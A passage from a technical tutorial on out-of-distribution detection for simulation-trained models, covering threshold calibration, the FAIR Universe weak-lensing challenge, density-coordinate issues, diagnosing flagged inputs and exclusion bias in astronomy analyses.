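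A cut chosen for one score also does not carry over to another. The 2026 study excluded images scoring above 1.2, which removed 39% of the TNG100 images. The earlier study's cut at 1.0 looks stricter but marked a smaller share, and both the definition of the score and the sample of galaxies had changed between the two studies. Eisert and colleagues call 1.2 somewhat arbitrary and report that reasonable changes to it did not affect their results as long as they excluded the images with very high scores.

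### Thresholds that depend on noise or distance

A single threshold can give the right false-positive rate overall but the wrong rate for almost every input. Suppose half of the simulated spectra are clean and half are noisy. A feature has mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in the clean spectra and 2 in the noisy ones. A detector set to flag 5% of all simulations would flag values beyond ±3.3, which includes 0.1% of the clean spectra and 9.9% of the noisy ones. It would pass a clean spectrum with a value of 3.0, even though only 0.3% of clean simulations are that far from 0.

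The mix of inputs then also matters. If 90% of the real spectra are noisy, the detector flags 8.9% of ordinary spectra even with a perfect simulator.

The simplest remedy is to sort the calibration inputs into bins of similar noise and compute a threshold for each bin. In the example, the thresholds become ±1.96 for clean spectra and ±3.92 for noisy ones. Each bin needs at least ten calibration inputs beyond its threshold, so ten bins at a false-positive rate of 1% require at least 10,000 simulations. Fitting the threshold as a smooth function of the noise requires fewer simulations. The white dwarf study, described later, uses a threshold that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

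Hyndman and Frazier describe a related approach, which scores an input by its density given the covariate $u$ (here the noise level):

$$s(x \mid u) = \log \hat p\big(f(x), u\big) - \log \hat p(u).$$

This compares a noisy spectrum with other noisy spectra, but it doesn't remove the need for separate thresholds, because a wider density is also lower, as with the Gaussian mixtures earlier. If each of 20 features varies twice as much in noisy spectra, their log density is about 14 lower, and a common threshold would again flag mostly noisy spectra.

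A plausible correction can reverse the problem. On synthetic test images, Dolgov found that a fixed error radius in metres contained the true position for 92.9% of the nearest fifth of spacecraft and 80.9% of the farthest. Making the radius proportional to distance changed these figures to 73.9% and 96.4%. Binning by distance would have set the radius from measured errors instead of a guess about how they grow, but it would not have closed the simulation-to-real gap. Under the harsh lamp, the fixed radius contained 58.4% of the nearest positions and 0.1% of the farthest.

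The covariate must mean the same thing in simulations and real data, and the effect one hopes to find should not change it. If stray light causes the software to overestimate the noise in a clean spectrum, the detector will compare that spectrum with noisy simulations and may fail to flag it.

### How many flags are correct

In the earlier survey of 10,000 inputs, 2% of them OOD, a 5% false-positive rate produced 490 false flags. If the detector's recall is 60% instead of 80%, it finds 120 of the 200 OOD inputs, so about one flag in five is correct.

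If the false-positive rate is really 20%, there are 1,960 false flags, and even a detector that found all 200 OOD inputs would have less than 10% of its flags correct. In the single-feature detector, a shift of only 1.1 standard deviations raises the false-positive rate for ordinary real inputs from 5% to 20%.

The table shows how other thresholds would perform if the scores of OOD and ordinary inputs followed Gaussians of equal width, spaced to give 60% recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

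| False-positive rate | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 23 | 10 | 70% |
| 1% | 33% | 67 | 98 | 41% |
| 5% | 60% | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| 20% | 85% | 171 | 1,960 | 8% |

The best row depends on how much worse it is to miss an OOD input than to raise a false flag. Going from 1% to 5% finds 53 more OOD inputs but adds 392 false flags, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false flag. Going from 5% to 20% finds 51 more but adds 1,470 false flags, so a miss would have to be about 29 times as bad. A false flag that an expert can check by glancing at a spectrum for ten seconds does less harm than one that makes a robot stop walking, so the two applications would need different thresholds.

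The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the real inputs' p-values to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of flags that are false at or below $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $jq/m$, and flags the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the bound on false flags holds on average over calibration sets, even though p-values that share a calibration set are dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also discusses this dependence.

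In the example above, $q = 10\%$ would flag only about five of the 200 OOD inputs. The procedure would also need p-values below about 0.00006. With $n$ calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set would need about 18,000 inputs. The procedure still requires exchangeability, and small departures from it matter more than at a 5% threshold. If the simulator underestimates how often ordinary real inputs reach the far tail, their p-values will be too small near the procedure's cutoff.

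## Testing whether the detector works

Users can measure the detector's false-positive rate on held-out simulations, but measuring recall requires OOD inputs, and they have to use substitutes for the real ones. It is best to report recall separately for each kind of substitute, because an average across kinds depends mostly on how many examples of each the test set contains.

### Substitutes for real outliers

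The simplest substitute is a class that the simulator already produces. For the thirty-isotope identifier, this means removing an isotope from the training data, rebuilding the detector and counting how many spectra of that isotope it flags. Rebuilding has to include the features, scaling constants, bandwidth and threshold. A network that learned its features with the isotope present has probably learned to separate it from the others, which would make the measured recall too high.

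Leaving out each of thirty isotopes in turn, with 1,000 spectra per isotope, gives 30,000 test spectra but only thirty examples of an unknown isotope. If recall is 95% for twenty of them and 20% for the other ten, the average is 70%, but no isotope has recall near that value, and the next unknown isotope could belong to either group. The left-out spectra also have the simulator's own noise and calibration, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector flags differences caused by physics missing from the simulator.

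For a continuous parameter, the test leaves out a range of values, and the choice of range matters. A walking robot trained on friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1, except 0.7 to 0.8, can probably cope with the gap. Leaving out everything below 0.6 is closer to the case of the wet tile, where friction is lower than anything in training.

A second simulator can test whether the detector catches missing physics, at least where the two simulators differ. Diao and colleagues ran this kind of test with baryonic maps. If both simulators share an error, however, recall will not reveal it. High recall can also come from incidental differences, such as in pixel smoothing or the mix of objects. Matching the parameters and passing both sets of outputs through the same noise and instrument steps helps reduce these differences.

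Injected defects allow finer control because one can vary their strength and record both the model's error and the detector's recall. In the earlier example, each star has one temperature from its colour and another from its absorption lines. The network outputs their average, and their difference has a standard deviation of 141 K in the simulations. Suppose a detector uses only this difference and flags 1% of simulated stars, and dust then lowers the colour temperature of every star.

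| Colour temperature lowered by | Error in the answer | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 K | 50 K | 3% |
| 200 K | 100 K | 12% |
| 400 K | 200 K | 60% |
| 600 K | 300 K | 95% |

The temperature estimate has an ordinary measurement error of 71 K. If an additional 100 K of error from dust is too much, the detector misses 88% of the stars at the dust level where the error reaches that limit. Testing only the strongest dust would have given a recall of 95%.

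Known rare real objects, which the white dwarf study uses, are the only one of these substitutes measured with the real instrument. There are usually few of them, so the estimate of recall is imprecise. If the detector flags 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Objects that have already been found also tend to be bright or extreme, so recall is probably higher on them than on those still undiscovered. The flag rate among ordinary real objects should be reported with the recall, because 80% recall is weak evidence that the detector works if it also flags 60% of ordinary objects.

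All of these inputs are strange by accident, and density-based detectors are not a defence against inputs designed to deceive them.

### The FAIR Universe weak-lensing challenge

People who build both a detector and its test set can easily choose outliers that suit the detector without meaning to. A competition with hidden outliers avoids this. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for weak-lensing maps. In the first phase, entrants had to estimate two cosmological parameters, the share of matter in the universe, $\Omega_m$, and $S_8$, which measures how strongly matter clumps. In the second phase, they have to give each map an out-of-distribution (OOD) score.

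The maps imitate one part of a survey by the Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. For each of 101 combinations of the two parameters, the organisers ran three dark matter simulations covering different distances and traced light rays through them. They produced 256 maps per combination, 25,856 in all, each 1,424 by 176 pixels. Participants themselves add noise for 30 galaxies per square arcminute, and can draw new noise as often as they like.

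The training maps include two known sources of error. One is the effect of baryonic matter, which the organisers imitate by weakening the small-scale structure, using two adjustable parameters. The other is uncertainty in the galaxies' distances, which they represent with a third parameter that shifts all the distances together. These three nuisance parameters vary from map to map, so a map with extreme but allowed values is in-distribution, and a good detector should not flag it.

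Some of the second phase's test maps come from simulations with different physical assumptions. Participants receive no examples of these maps and no description of how the organisers made them. The score is the mean recall over 100 false-positive rates, spaced evenly in their logarithm from 0.001 to 0.05:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \text{recall}(\alpha_i).$$

Half of these rates are below 0.7%, so detectors score higher if they still find outliers when false alarms must be rare. A detector that guesses has recall equal to its false-positive rate, which gives it a score of about 0.013.

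The organisers supplied three baseline detectors. The first summarises a map by its power spectrum, which measures the strength of structure at each scale. Its OOD score is the misfit that remains after fitting the cosmological parameters. The second does the same but replaces the power spectrum with two parameter estimates from a convolutional network. The third is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each map to eight numbers and tries to rebuild it, with a score based on the reconstruction error. The last two columns of the table give the recalls implied by the second-phase scores, assuming that the detector scores for in-distribution and OOD maps follow Gaussians of equal width.

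| Method | First-phase score | Second-phase score | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 4.58 | 0.2143 | 47% | 6% |
| Autoencoder | – | 0.1307 | 33% | 3% |
| Convolutional network | 8.68 | 0.1053 | 28% | 2% |
| Random scores | – | 0.0128 | 5% | 0.1% |

The conversion is only a rough guide, because the test set contains several categories of OOD map. If one category made up a fifth of the total, a detector that found every map in it and guessed on the rest would also score about 0.21. Recall for each category would be more informative, but publishing it during the competition would reveal part of the hidden physics.

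The autoencoder's result is not very surprising. Eight numbers cannot describe the random structure in 250,624 pixels, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error is probably close to the map's total variance. In that total, a surplus at one scale can cancel a deficit at another. The power spectrum measures the variance at each scale separately, so it can detect the deficit.

### Why the better estimator was the worse detector

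The convolutional network was much better than the power spectrum at estimating the parameters (8.68 against 4.58, where higher is better), yet its OOD score was half as high. The cause lies mostly in how the baseline uses it. The misfit is

$$\chi^2 = \big[d - \mu(\hat\theta)\big]^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big[d - \mu(\hat\theta)\big],$$

where $d$ contains the map's statistics, $\mu(\theta)$ is their average in simulations with parameters $\theta$, $\Sigma$ is their covariance and $\hat\theta$ is the best fit. For the network, $d$ is its own two estimates. Fitting two parameters to two numbers nearly always succeeds, however odd the map is, and leaves almost no misfit to measure.

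A simplified version shows what the fit removes. Suppose the $n$ statistics are whitened and their averages depend linearly on the two parameters, $\mu(\theta) = A\theta$. The possible averages then form a plane. If $P$ is the projection onto that plane, the smallest misfit is

$$\chi^2_{\min} = \lVert (I-P)\,d \rVert^2.$$

If the simulator omits an effect that adds $\delta$ to the statistics, the component $P\delta$ shifts only the parameter estimates, and the remainder, $(I-P)\delta$, raises only the misfit. With $n=2$, the plane is the whole space, so the misfit is zero for every map. The real baseline did better than chance, presumably because its averages are not exactly linear in the parameters and the parameters have a limited range.

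So the result doesn't mean that accurate networks make bad detectors. Activations from an earlier layer of the same network would provide many more numbers to check. One could also compare the map's power spectrum with the average spectrum for the parameters the network estimates. That check would even detect effects within the plane if they shift the network's estimate and the power spectrum by different amounts.

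### The second phase so far

Submissions were due to close in October 2026. In a later paper with the same main title, which covers the first phase, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) call the second phase ongoing and report no final ranking or winning methods for it. They say they will withhold a new test set until the second phase ends. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) lists a FAIR Universe competition on distribution shifts among the 16 competitions it accepted for 2026.

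A few methods are public, including CMBEvolve, which Xu and Borrett (2026) demonstrated on the task in *Beyond AI as Assistants*. In this system, a language model proposes ideas for a detector, writes the code, runs it and modifies the more promising versions. The score rose over successive rounds. Xu and Borrett describe the OOD maps as having different parameter distributions from the training maps, whereas the organisers describe a difference in physical assumptions. These two kinds of shift call for different detectors, because new parameter values only move a map to a rarer part of the simulated range, while new physics can move it outside that range.

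When people or programs choose the best of many detectors by test score, they partly select for luck. Suppose 100 detectors are equally good, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will then be 0.025 too high on average. Measuring how good the chosen detector is therefore requires a second test set, used only once.

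Denario, an AI system that writes research papers, had no OOD examples either and made its own by blurring the noiseless maps. Its paper *Robust Detection of Simulation Mismatch in Weak Lensing Maps with Conditional Scattering-Flows* reduces 417 wavelet statistics to three principal components and uses a normalising flow to estimate their density for given physical parameters. A map's score is the highest log-density it gets under any allowed parameters, so that maps with extreme but allowed parameters pass. Another Denario paper, *A Multi-View Likelihood-Ratio Ensemble of Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), also uses blurred maps, to test several flows together.

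The first detector's AUROC on blurred maps was 0.925, but its mean recall over the challenge's range of false-positive rates was only 0.149. If the scores of ordinary and blurred maps followed Gaussians of equal width, an AUROC of 0.925 would correspond to a mean recall of about 0.36. Some ordinary maps must therefore get scores as extreme as the blurred ones. Such maps have little effect on the AUROC but greatly reduce recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold at that rate is also uncertain, because it depended on about five of the 5,376 held-out maps.

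The score of 0.149 is not comparable with the leaderboard scores, because it comes from different outliers. Denario also puts chance at about 0.05, four times the correct value, and predicts that a power spectrum would do little better. But blurring changes the power spectrum directly. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the power at wavenumber $k$ by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$. With Denario's width of 1.5 pixels, this removes 59% of the signal's power at a wavelength of ten pixels. A fair test of a complicated detector on injected defects requires running a simple one on the same maps for comparison.

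The first phase suggests that in-distribution test data should include cosmologies absent from the training data. The public test maps had new noise and nuisance parameters but the same 101 cosmologies as the training maps. The team Cmbagent, following advice in the organisers' starter code, had also split its validation data by nuisance parameters. It came first on new maps of familiar cosmologies but missed the top three on ten unseen ones. Dai and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and their new test set uses 82 cosmologies absent from the training data.

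An OOD detector can overfit in the same way. If its calibration maps share their cosmologies with the training maps, it may flag acceptable maps that fall between two of the 101 grid points, which would make the real false-positive rate higher than the measured one. We can test for this by leaving out a whole cosmology from the middle of the grid and checking that the detector does not flag its maps.

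### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic objection is that no test of density estimation can show that low density is the right thing to look for. If $y = g(x)$ is a reversible change of coordinates, then

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant is the same stretching factor as in a normalising flow. Because it varies from point to point, two inputs can rank differently by density in $x$ than in $y$, even though $x$ and $y$ contain the same information.

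Suppose the logarithm of a spectral line's strength follows a standard Gaussian across the simulations. The table compares a weak line of strength 0.135 with a strong line of strength 2.72. The last row uses the share of simulated lines that are weaker than each one.

| Coordinate | Density, weak line | Density, strong line | More unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.399 | 0.089 | Strong line |
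| Logarithm of strength | 0.054 | 0.242 | Weak line |
| Share of weaker lines | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, take this to its conclusion. Even with the exact density, a suitable change of coordinates can produce nearly any ranking of the inputs. With one variable, the construction takes one line. Choose any positive function $s(x)$ that gives the desired ranking, and let $g$ have the slope

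$$g'(x) = \frac{p_X(x)}{s(x)}.$$

The density in the new coordinate is $p_X(x)/g'(x) = s(x)$. Better estimators and more simulations therefore can't determine which inputs are unusual. That also requires an assumption about the coordinates, which has to come from a source other than the estimators or simulations.

One way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to compare the density with a reference density $p_0$ for unfamiliar inputs. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, so the ratio $p(x)/p_0(x)$ stays the same. The difficulty is then choosing $p_0$. Scoring by density alone amounts to assuming that $p_0$ is constant in the chosen features, which is also the assumption behind the Bayes formula in the introduction.

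People usually have reasons for their choice of coordinates. For example, they might divide a measurement by its noise for the physical reason that this makes equal distances about equally easy to detect. The objection does mean that a detector's performance depends on how good those reasons are, and that it needs to be tested on outliers, even though the substitutes for real outliers have weaknesses. One can also measure how much the choice of coordinates matters by replacing a few features with their logarithms, resetting the threshold and counting the flags that change, as with the bandwidth.

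### Unfamiliar features and wrong answers

A feature-based OOD detector finds inputs with unusual features, and one based on class probabilities finds inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. Li and colleagues object that neither is the same as finding inputs from a different distribution or inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

They are logically right, and the projection above is close to the worst possible case. The part of an effect that raises the misfit is exactly the part that doesn't change the parameter estimates. But an effect strong enough to cause a large misfit often also has a part that shifts the estimates. Suppose there are 20 whitened statistics and two parameters, and an effect points in a random direction. On average, 18/20 of its squared length goes into the misfit and 2/20 into the parameters. An effect that raises $\chi^2$ by 36 then typically shifts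 the estimates by about two standard errors. A large misfit is therefore a good reason to doubt the estimates, although an effect that closely mimics a change in the parameters would shift them without noticeably raising the misfit.

How well density scores track errors seems to vary a lot. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiments, the discrepancy measure rose with the error for contaminated reaction times but not for unfamiliar digits. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a network to sort real galaxy images into nine shape classes by their distance from a learned reference point for each class. It classified 97% correctly. Galaxies that were misclassified or classified with low confidence had more evenly spread class probabilities and lower minimum-distance scores. The score is presumably the negative distance, so a low score means the galaxy is far from even the nearest reference point.

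That result is only limited support for using distance to find wrong answers, because it follows partly from the geometry. If two reference points are a distance $D$ apart, a galaxy equally far from both must be at least $D/2$ from each. Galaxies on the border between two classes, which a network often misclassifies, are therefore far from every reference point even if the training data contain thousands like them. A density estimate would give them an ordinary score. Prakash and colleagues also required at least 75% of volunteers to agree on the shape for six of the nine classes, which removed many of the galaxies most likely to be misclassified.

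### Measuring error against the density score

The wrong-question objection can't be settled in general, but for a particular model and detector it is easy to measure how closely low density tracks error. One needs inputs whose true answers are known and which differ from the training data in plausible ways:

1. Collect outputs of a second simulator, simulations with injected defects, or real inputs with independently measured answers. Include ordinary inputs in realistic proportions.
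2. Decide how large an error counts as wrong before looking at the scores.
3. Run the model and the detector on every input, and count the four combinations of flagged or not and right or wrong.

With 10,000 spectra and a tolerance of 300 K, say, the result might be:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 420 | 180 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 9,180 | 220 | 2.3% |
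| All | 9,600 | 400 | 4% |

A flagged answer is 13 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But the detector misses 55% of the wrong answers, and 70% of the answers it flags are right. Discarding all flagged spectra would remove 6% of the data and reduce the share of wrong answers from 4% to 2.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use.

The detector should also be compared with a baseline. The model usually supplies an error bar, so one baseline is to discard the 600 spectra with the largest error bars, which removes the same amount of data. If that removes 250 wrong answers, the density score is worse on its own. It may still be useful if most of the 180 wrong answers it finds are not among those 250, so the overlap is worth counting too.

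Noise can make the table misleading. Suppose half the spectra are clean, with 1% flagged and 1% wrong, and half are noisy, with 9% flagged and 9% wrong, and that flags and errors are unrelated within each half. Over all the spectra, 8.2% of flagged answers are wrong but only 4.8% of unflagged ones. The detector appears to find errors when it only finds noise, which the user could have measured directly from the spectrum. Separate tables for each noise level would show that flags don't predict errors among equally noisy spectra.

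A single threshold also discards information about how error varies with density. Splitting the inputs into ten equal groups by density score and plotting the typical error in each shows whether error rises steadily as density falls, or only in the lowest group. If the curve is flat, moving the threshold won't help, and the features are the first thing to reconsider. If error starts rising at densities well above the threshold, raising the threshold may be worth the extra false flags.

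The FAIR Universe maps would suit this measurement. The organisers simulated the OOD maps, so they presumably know the true cosmological parameters, and the first phase produced several accurate estimators. Once the second phase is over, they could run those estimators on the OOD maps and compare the errors with each entrant's OOD scores. That would show whether the winning detectors find the maps that lead to inaccurate parameter estimates or only the maps that look different from the training data.

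## Deciding what to do with flagged inputs

The right response to a flagged input depends on why it is unusual, which the flag does not show. A damaged spectrum needs to be observed again, while a star hotter than any simulated one means that more simulations are needed. Users should therefore diagnose at least a sample of the flagged inputs before choosing a policy for all of them.

### Finding the cause

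| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Many flags from one night, one detector or one part of the image | Repeat the observation, or compare two exposures |
| Missing class | Several flagged inputs resemble each other but no simulation | Look for groups among the flagged inputs' features |
| Wrong noise | Scores are low for many inputs recorded under the same conditions | Compare the scatter between repeated observations with the simulator's noise |
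| Parameters beyond the simulated range | The best-fitting parameters lie at the edge of the range | Run a few simulations beyond the edge |

Sorting the flagged spectra by date, detector and position takes little work and should come first. If most of them come from one night, nobody needs to examine them one by one.

For the rest, one can fit the simulator to the flagged input, subtract the best-fitting simulation and examine the remainder. For the earlier 3,000-pixel spectrum with noise $\sigma$, the squared remainder summed over all pixels is normally $3{,}000\sigma^2 \pm 77\sigma^2$. If the real noise is 10% larger than the simulated noise, the total rises to $3{,}630\sigma^2$. A cosmic ray that adds $18\sigma$ to each of two pixels raises it to about $3{,}650\sigma^2$. These totals are nearly equal, but the excess is spread over the whole spectrum in the first case and confined to two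 pixels in the second.

The parameter range was probably too narrow if the best fit lies at its edge and simulations beyond that edge bring the residual back to normal. A best fit at the edge is not enough evidence by itself, because an extreme parameter value can also mimic the effect of physics missing from the simulator.

A random sample of the flagged inputs is better to examine than the ones with the lowest scores, since badly damaged data may dominate those. If 20 of 50 flags chosen at random from 500 are corrupted, the estimated share among all 500 is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 53%.

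### Sorting suspect inputs by density

For classifiers, part of the diagnosis can be automatic. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) sort inputs that an uncertainty measure has flagged, using kernel density estimates in the network's feature space. They count an input as OOD if its density is below that of every training example.

For the other suspect inputs, they use a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. They group these examples by true class and predicted class, and estimate a separate density for each group. Let $\hat p_{a\to b}(x)$ be the density at $x$ of examples from class $a$ that the model assigned to class $b$, and let $\hat c$ be the class it predicts for $x$. The two scores are

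$$B(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} \hat p_{c\to c}(x), \qquad M(x) = \sum_{c \neq \hat c} \hat p_{c\to \hat c}(x).$$

A high $B$ means that $x$ lies near correctly classified examples of other classes. A high $M$ means that $x$ lies near examples that the model wrongly gave the same label as $x$.

| Category | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | Unlike all training examples | Labelled data from that region |
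| Boundary | High $B$ | Fine-tune the model |
| High misclassification | High $M$ | Different features or a different training set |
| Both | High $B$ and $M$ | Fine-tune, perhaps with more data |
| Other | None of these | The answer may be fine after all |

On a test set of ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, the method flagged all the clothing and none of the digits as OOD. It identified the boundary cases with precision and recall of about 96%. Clothing is easy to distinguish from digits, so the perfect result is weak evidence that the method can detect subtler outliers.

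In a comparison of uncertainty measures, the 5% of inputs on which an ensemble of networks was least certain were almost all clothing. Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the answer changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off, rated some of the clothing among the most certain inputs. Since the method only sorts inputs that are already suspect, it would miss those pictures unless the density check also ran on its own.

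The averages can make $M$ unreliable because a group with a single misclassified example has the same total weight as a group with a thousand. One wrong label in the validation set can therefore make every nearby input look suspect. For a simulation-trained model, the validation set is also simulated, so $M$ shows where the model errs on simulations. The OOD category still mixes corrupted data, missing classes and wrong noise.

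The rule for the OOD category has a more serious weakness, which is that a single training example sets the threshold. Suppose 100,000 simulated stars have temperatures spread evenly between 4,000 and 40,000 K, and the kernels are 1,000 K wide. The density is lowest at the two ends, where it is half that in the middle, so the rule flags practically every star outside the range. If one simulation then fails and produces a star at 100,000 K, only that star's own kernel contributes to the density there, which is about 1/7,000 of the density in the middle. This becomes the new threshold, so stars up to about 43,600 K pass.

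The paper's formula counts each example's own bump in that example's density, which limits how far a failed simulation can lower the threshold. If the user leaves that bump out, as is usually advisable, the failed simulation has almost no density, and even a star at 150,000 K passes. Setting the threshold at a low percentile of a calibration set avoids the problem, because one stray example barely moves a percentile.

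### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | A wrong answer does more harm than none | Biases averages over the remaining inputs |
| Send the input to a person | There are few flags, and a person can judge the input without the model | Takes expert time |
| Keep the answer with a warning | Users differ in how much error they can accept | Has no effect on users who ignore it |
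| Use a slower method | The simulator is adequate, but the network may be extrapolating | Does not correct a wrong simulator |
| Hand control to a safe fallback | A machine must act before anyone can look | False flags interrupt normal work |
| Adapt the inference | Some of the measurements or statistics are wrong | Depends on assumptions about the error |
| Extend the simulator and retrain | One known cause explains many flags | Takes the longest |

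The measured error rate among flagged inputs helps in deciding what to do with them. In the earlier example of 10,000 spectra, 30% of the 600 flagged answers were wrong. Withholding them is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 3.3 times as bad as a missing one. If an expert needs five minutes per spectrum, checking all 600 takes 50 hours and catches at most 180 wrong answers, or about one for every 17 minutes of work.

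One can also use two thresholds. A catalogue might attach a warning to inputs below the 5% threshold and withhold answers only below the 0.1% threshold.

A fallback must not depend on the input that triggered the flag. If glare blinds a robot's camera, a fallback that steers by the same camera is no safer. Stopping isn't always safe, since a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall. With a fast monitor such as RAPT, the normal controller should resume only after the scores have stayed ordinary for some time. Otherwise control could switch back and forth several times a second.

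### What exclusion does to the results

Eisert and colleagues' cut at a score of 1.2 reduced the real galaxies from 100,946 to 63,403. They applied the same cut to the simulated training galaxies, which reduced one simulation from 81,901 images to 50,174 and the other from 14,947 to 10,834. The network then trained only on simulated galaxies that resemble real ones.

Conclusions from the remaining sample may apply only to galaxies that the simulations can reproduce. Eisert and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the cut may remove blue disks as well as larger, more asymmetric and more concentrated galaxies. That could affect one of their main findings. At intermediate masses, the share of a galaxy's stars that formed in other galaxies and arrived later, mostly through mergers, was 10 to 15 percentage points lower in real galaxies than in simulated ones. This share is typically low in disk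 galaxies, around 10%, so if the cut removed mainly disks, the difference between all real galaxies and the simulated ones may be even larger.

The cut may also have been stricter than necessary. Eisert and colleagues tested their model on EAGLE, a separate simulation with known galaxy histories, and found that accuracy didn't change significantly with the score, even though some scores exceeded 1.2. But the test used only 1,566 images, made with the same treatment of dust and sky background as the training images, so it can't reveal errors that both sets share.

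Their public catalogue gives estimates for more than 750,000 real galaxies, about twelve times as many as the selected sample, so its users face the same decision.

A small example shows how exclusion can bias an average. Suppose a survey contains 6,000 round galaxies, in which 40% of the stars came from mergers on average, and 4,000 disks, in which 10% did. The average over all galaxies is 28%. The simulator reproduces round galaxies better, so the detector flags 15% of them but 60% of the disks. Excluding the flagged galaxies leaves 5,100 round ones and 1,600 disks, with an average of

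$$\frac{5{,}100 \times 40\% + 1{,}600 \times 10\%}{6{,}700} = 32.8\%.$$

The model's answer can be exactly right for every remaining galaxy and the average is still 4.8 percentage points too high. If the shares vary by 10 points within each type, the standard error is only about 0.2 points, so the error bar gives no hint of the bias. In general, if $Y$ is the quantity of interest and $K$ is 1 for inputs that remain and 0 for the others,

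$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid K=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,K)}{P(K=1)}.$$

Exclusion is therefore harmless to the average only if being flagged is uncorrelated with the quantity being averaged.

If the galaxy type is known independently of the model, weighting can correct the average. Dividing the number of remaining round galaxies by 0.85 and the number of remaining disks by 0.4 restores the original counts of 6,000 and 4,000, which brings the average back to 28%. This assumes that the excluded disks resemble the remaining ones. If merger stars make up only 5% of the excluded disks, the true average is 26.8%, but weighting still gives 28%.

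Without such an assumption, the 3,300 excluded galaxies could have any share between 0% and 100%, so the overall average could be anywhere from 22% to 55%.

### Sending unusual data to a slower method

A network for simulation-based inference can be wrong in two ways. The simulator it learned from may be wrong, or the network may fail to give the answer the simulator implies. A slower method can correct only the second error.

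*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for such networks, compares them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC draws samples from the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. Once it has converged, its samples follow the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. But a network that receives unfamiliar data may return a distribution that isn't the posterior of any model.

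To detect such data, BayesFlow 2 compares the learned summaries of real data with those of simulations, for example by Mahalanobis distance or MMD. Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. They recommend this for inference, but extra summaries can also help detection, as they did in Schmitt and colleagues' test.

The library also includes the tools for a procedure that Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, designed for analysing thousands of data sets:

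1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the data set's summaries from those of the training simulations. If it is below the 95th percentile of the training distances, accept the network's answer.
2. Otherwise, reweight the network's samples. A sample $\theta_s$ gets the weight
$$w_s = \frac{p(y \mid \theta_s)\,p(\theta_s)}{q(\theta_s \mid y)},$$
where $p(\theta)$ is the prior, $p(y \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood of the data $y$, and $q$ is the network's estimate of the posterior. Accept the result unless a few samples have nearly all the weight, which the procedure checks by fitting a curve to the largest weights. The fitted shape parameter must be at most 0.7.
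3. If reweighting fails, run MCMC, starting from the network's samples. If that doesn't converge either, run it for longer or revise the model.

The researchers tried this on four problems. The last column of the table is their estimate for running MCMC on every data set.

| Problem | Data sets | Accepted at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unresolved | Workflow | MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
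| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

Together, the four analyses took half a day instead of about ten days. The yes-or-no data came from the same distribution as the training data, and step 1 flagged 4.8% of them, close to the expected 5%. It flagged 10.0% of the human data sets and 15.4% of the mouse data sets, which suggests a real difference from the simulations. For the extreme values, the researchers had deliberately drawn the test parameters from a wider prior.

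Reweighting took at most about three seconds per accepted data set, so false flags do little harm here and a fairly high false-positive rate is reasonable. Li and colleagues even suggest sending every data set to step 2 if the likelihood is quick to compute. The density check is most useful when the likelihood is slow to compute. Many simulators have no computable likelihood, so neither step 2 nor this form of step 3 is available for them.

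None of the steps corrects a wrong simulator. The dusty star, for example, has a true temperature of 6,000 K, but its colour gives a temperature 1,000 K too low. The simulator's exact posterior is centred at about 5,500 K with a standard deviation of 71 K, so the true temperature is seven standard deviations away.

The network also outputs about 5,500 K. Reweighting would produce well-behaved weights and the answer would pass, because the method compares the network's output with the simulator's posterior, not with the star's true temperature. If step 1 flags the star, that flag may be the only sign of the error, so the user should keep it even if the answer passes a later step.

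### Adapting the inference to the data

If only some of the measurements in a data set are wrong, one can limit their influence without retraining the network. Khoo and colleagues do this with minimum-distance summaries, adjusting the summary $s$ that the network receives.

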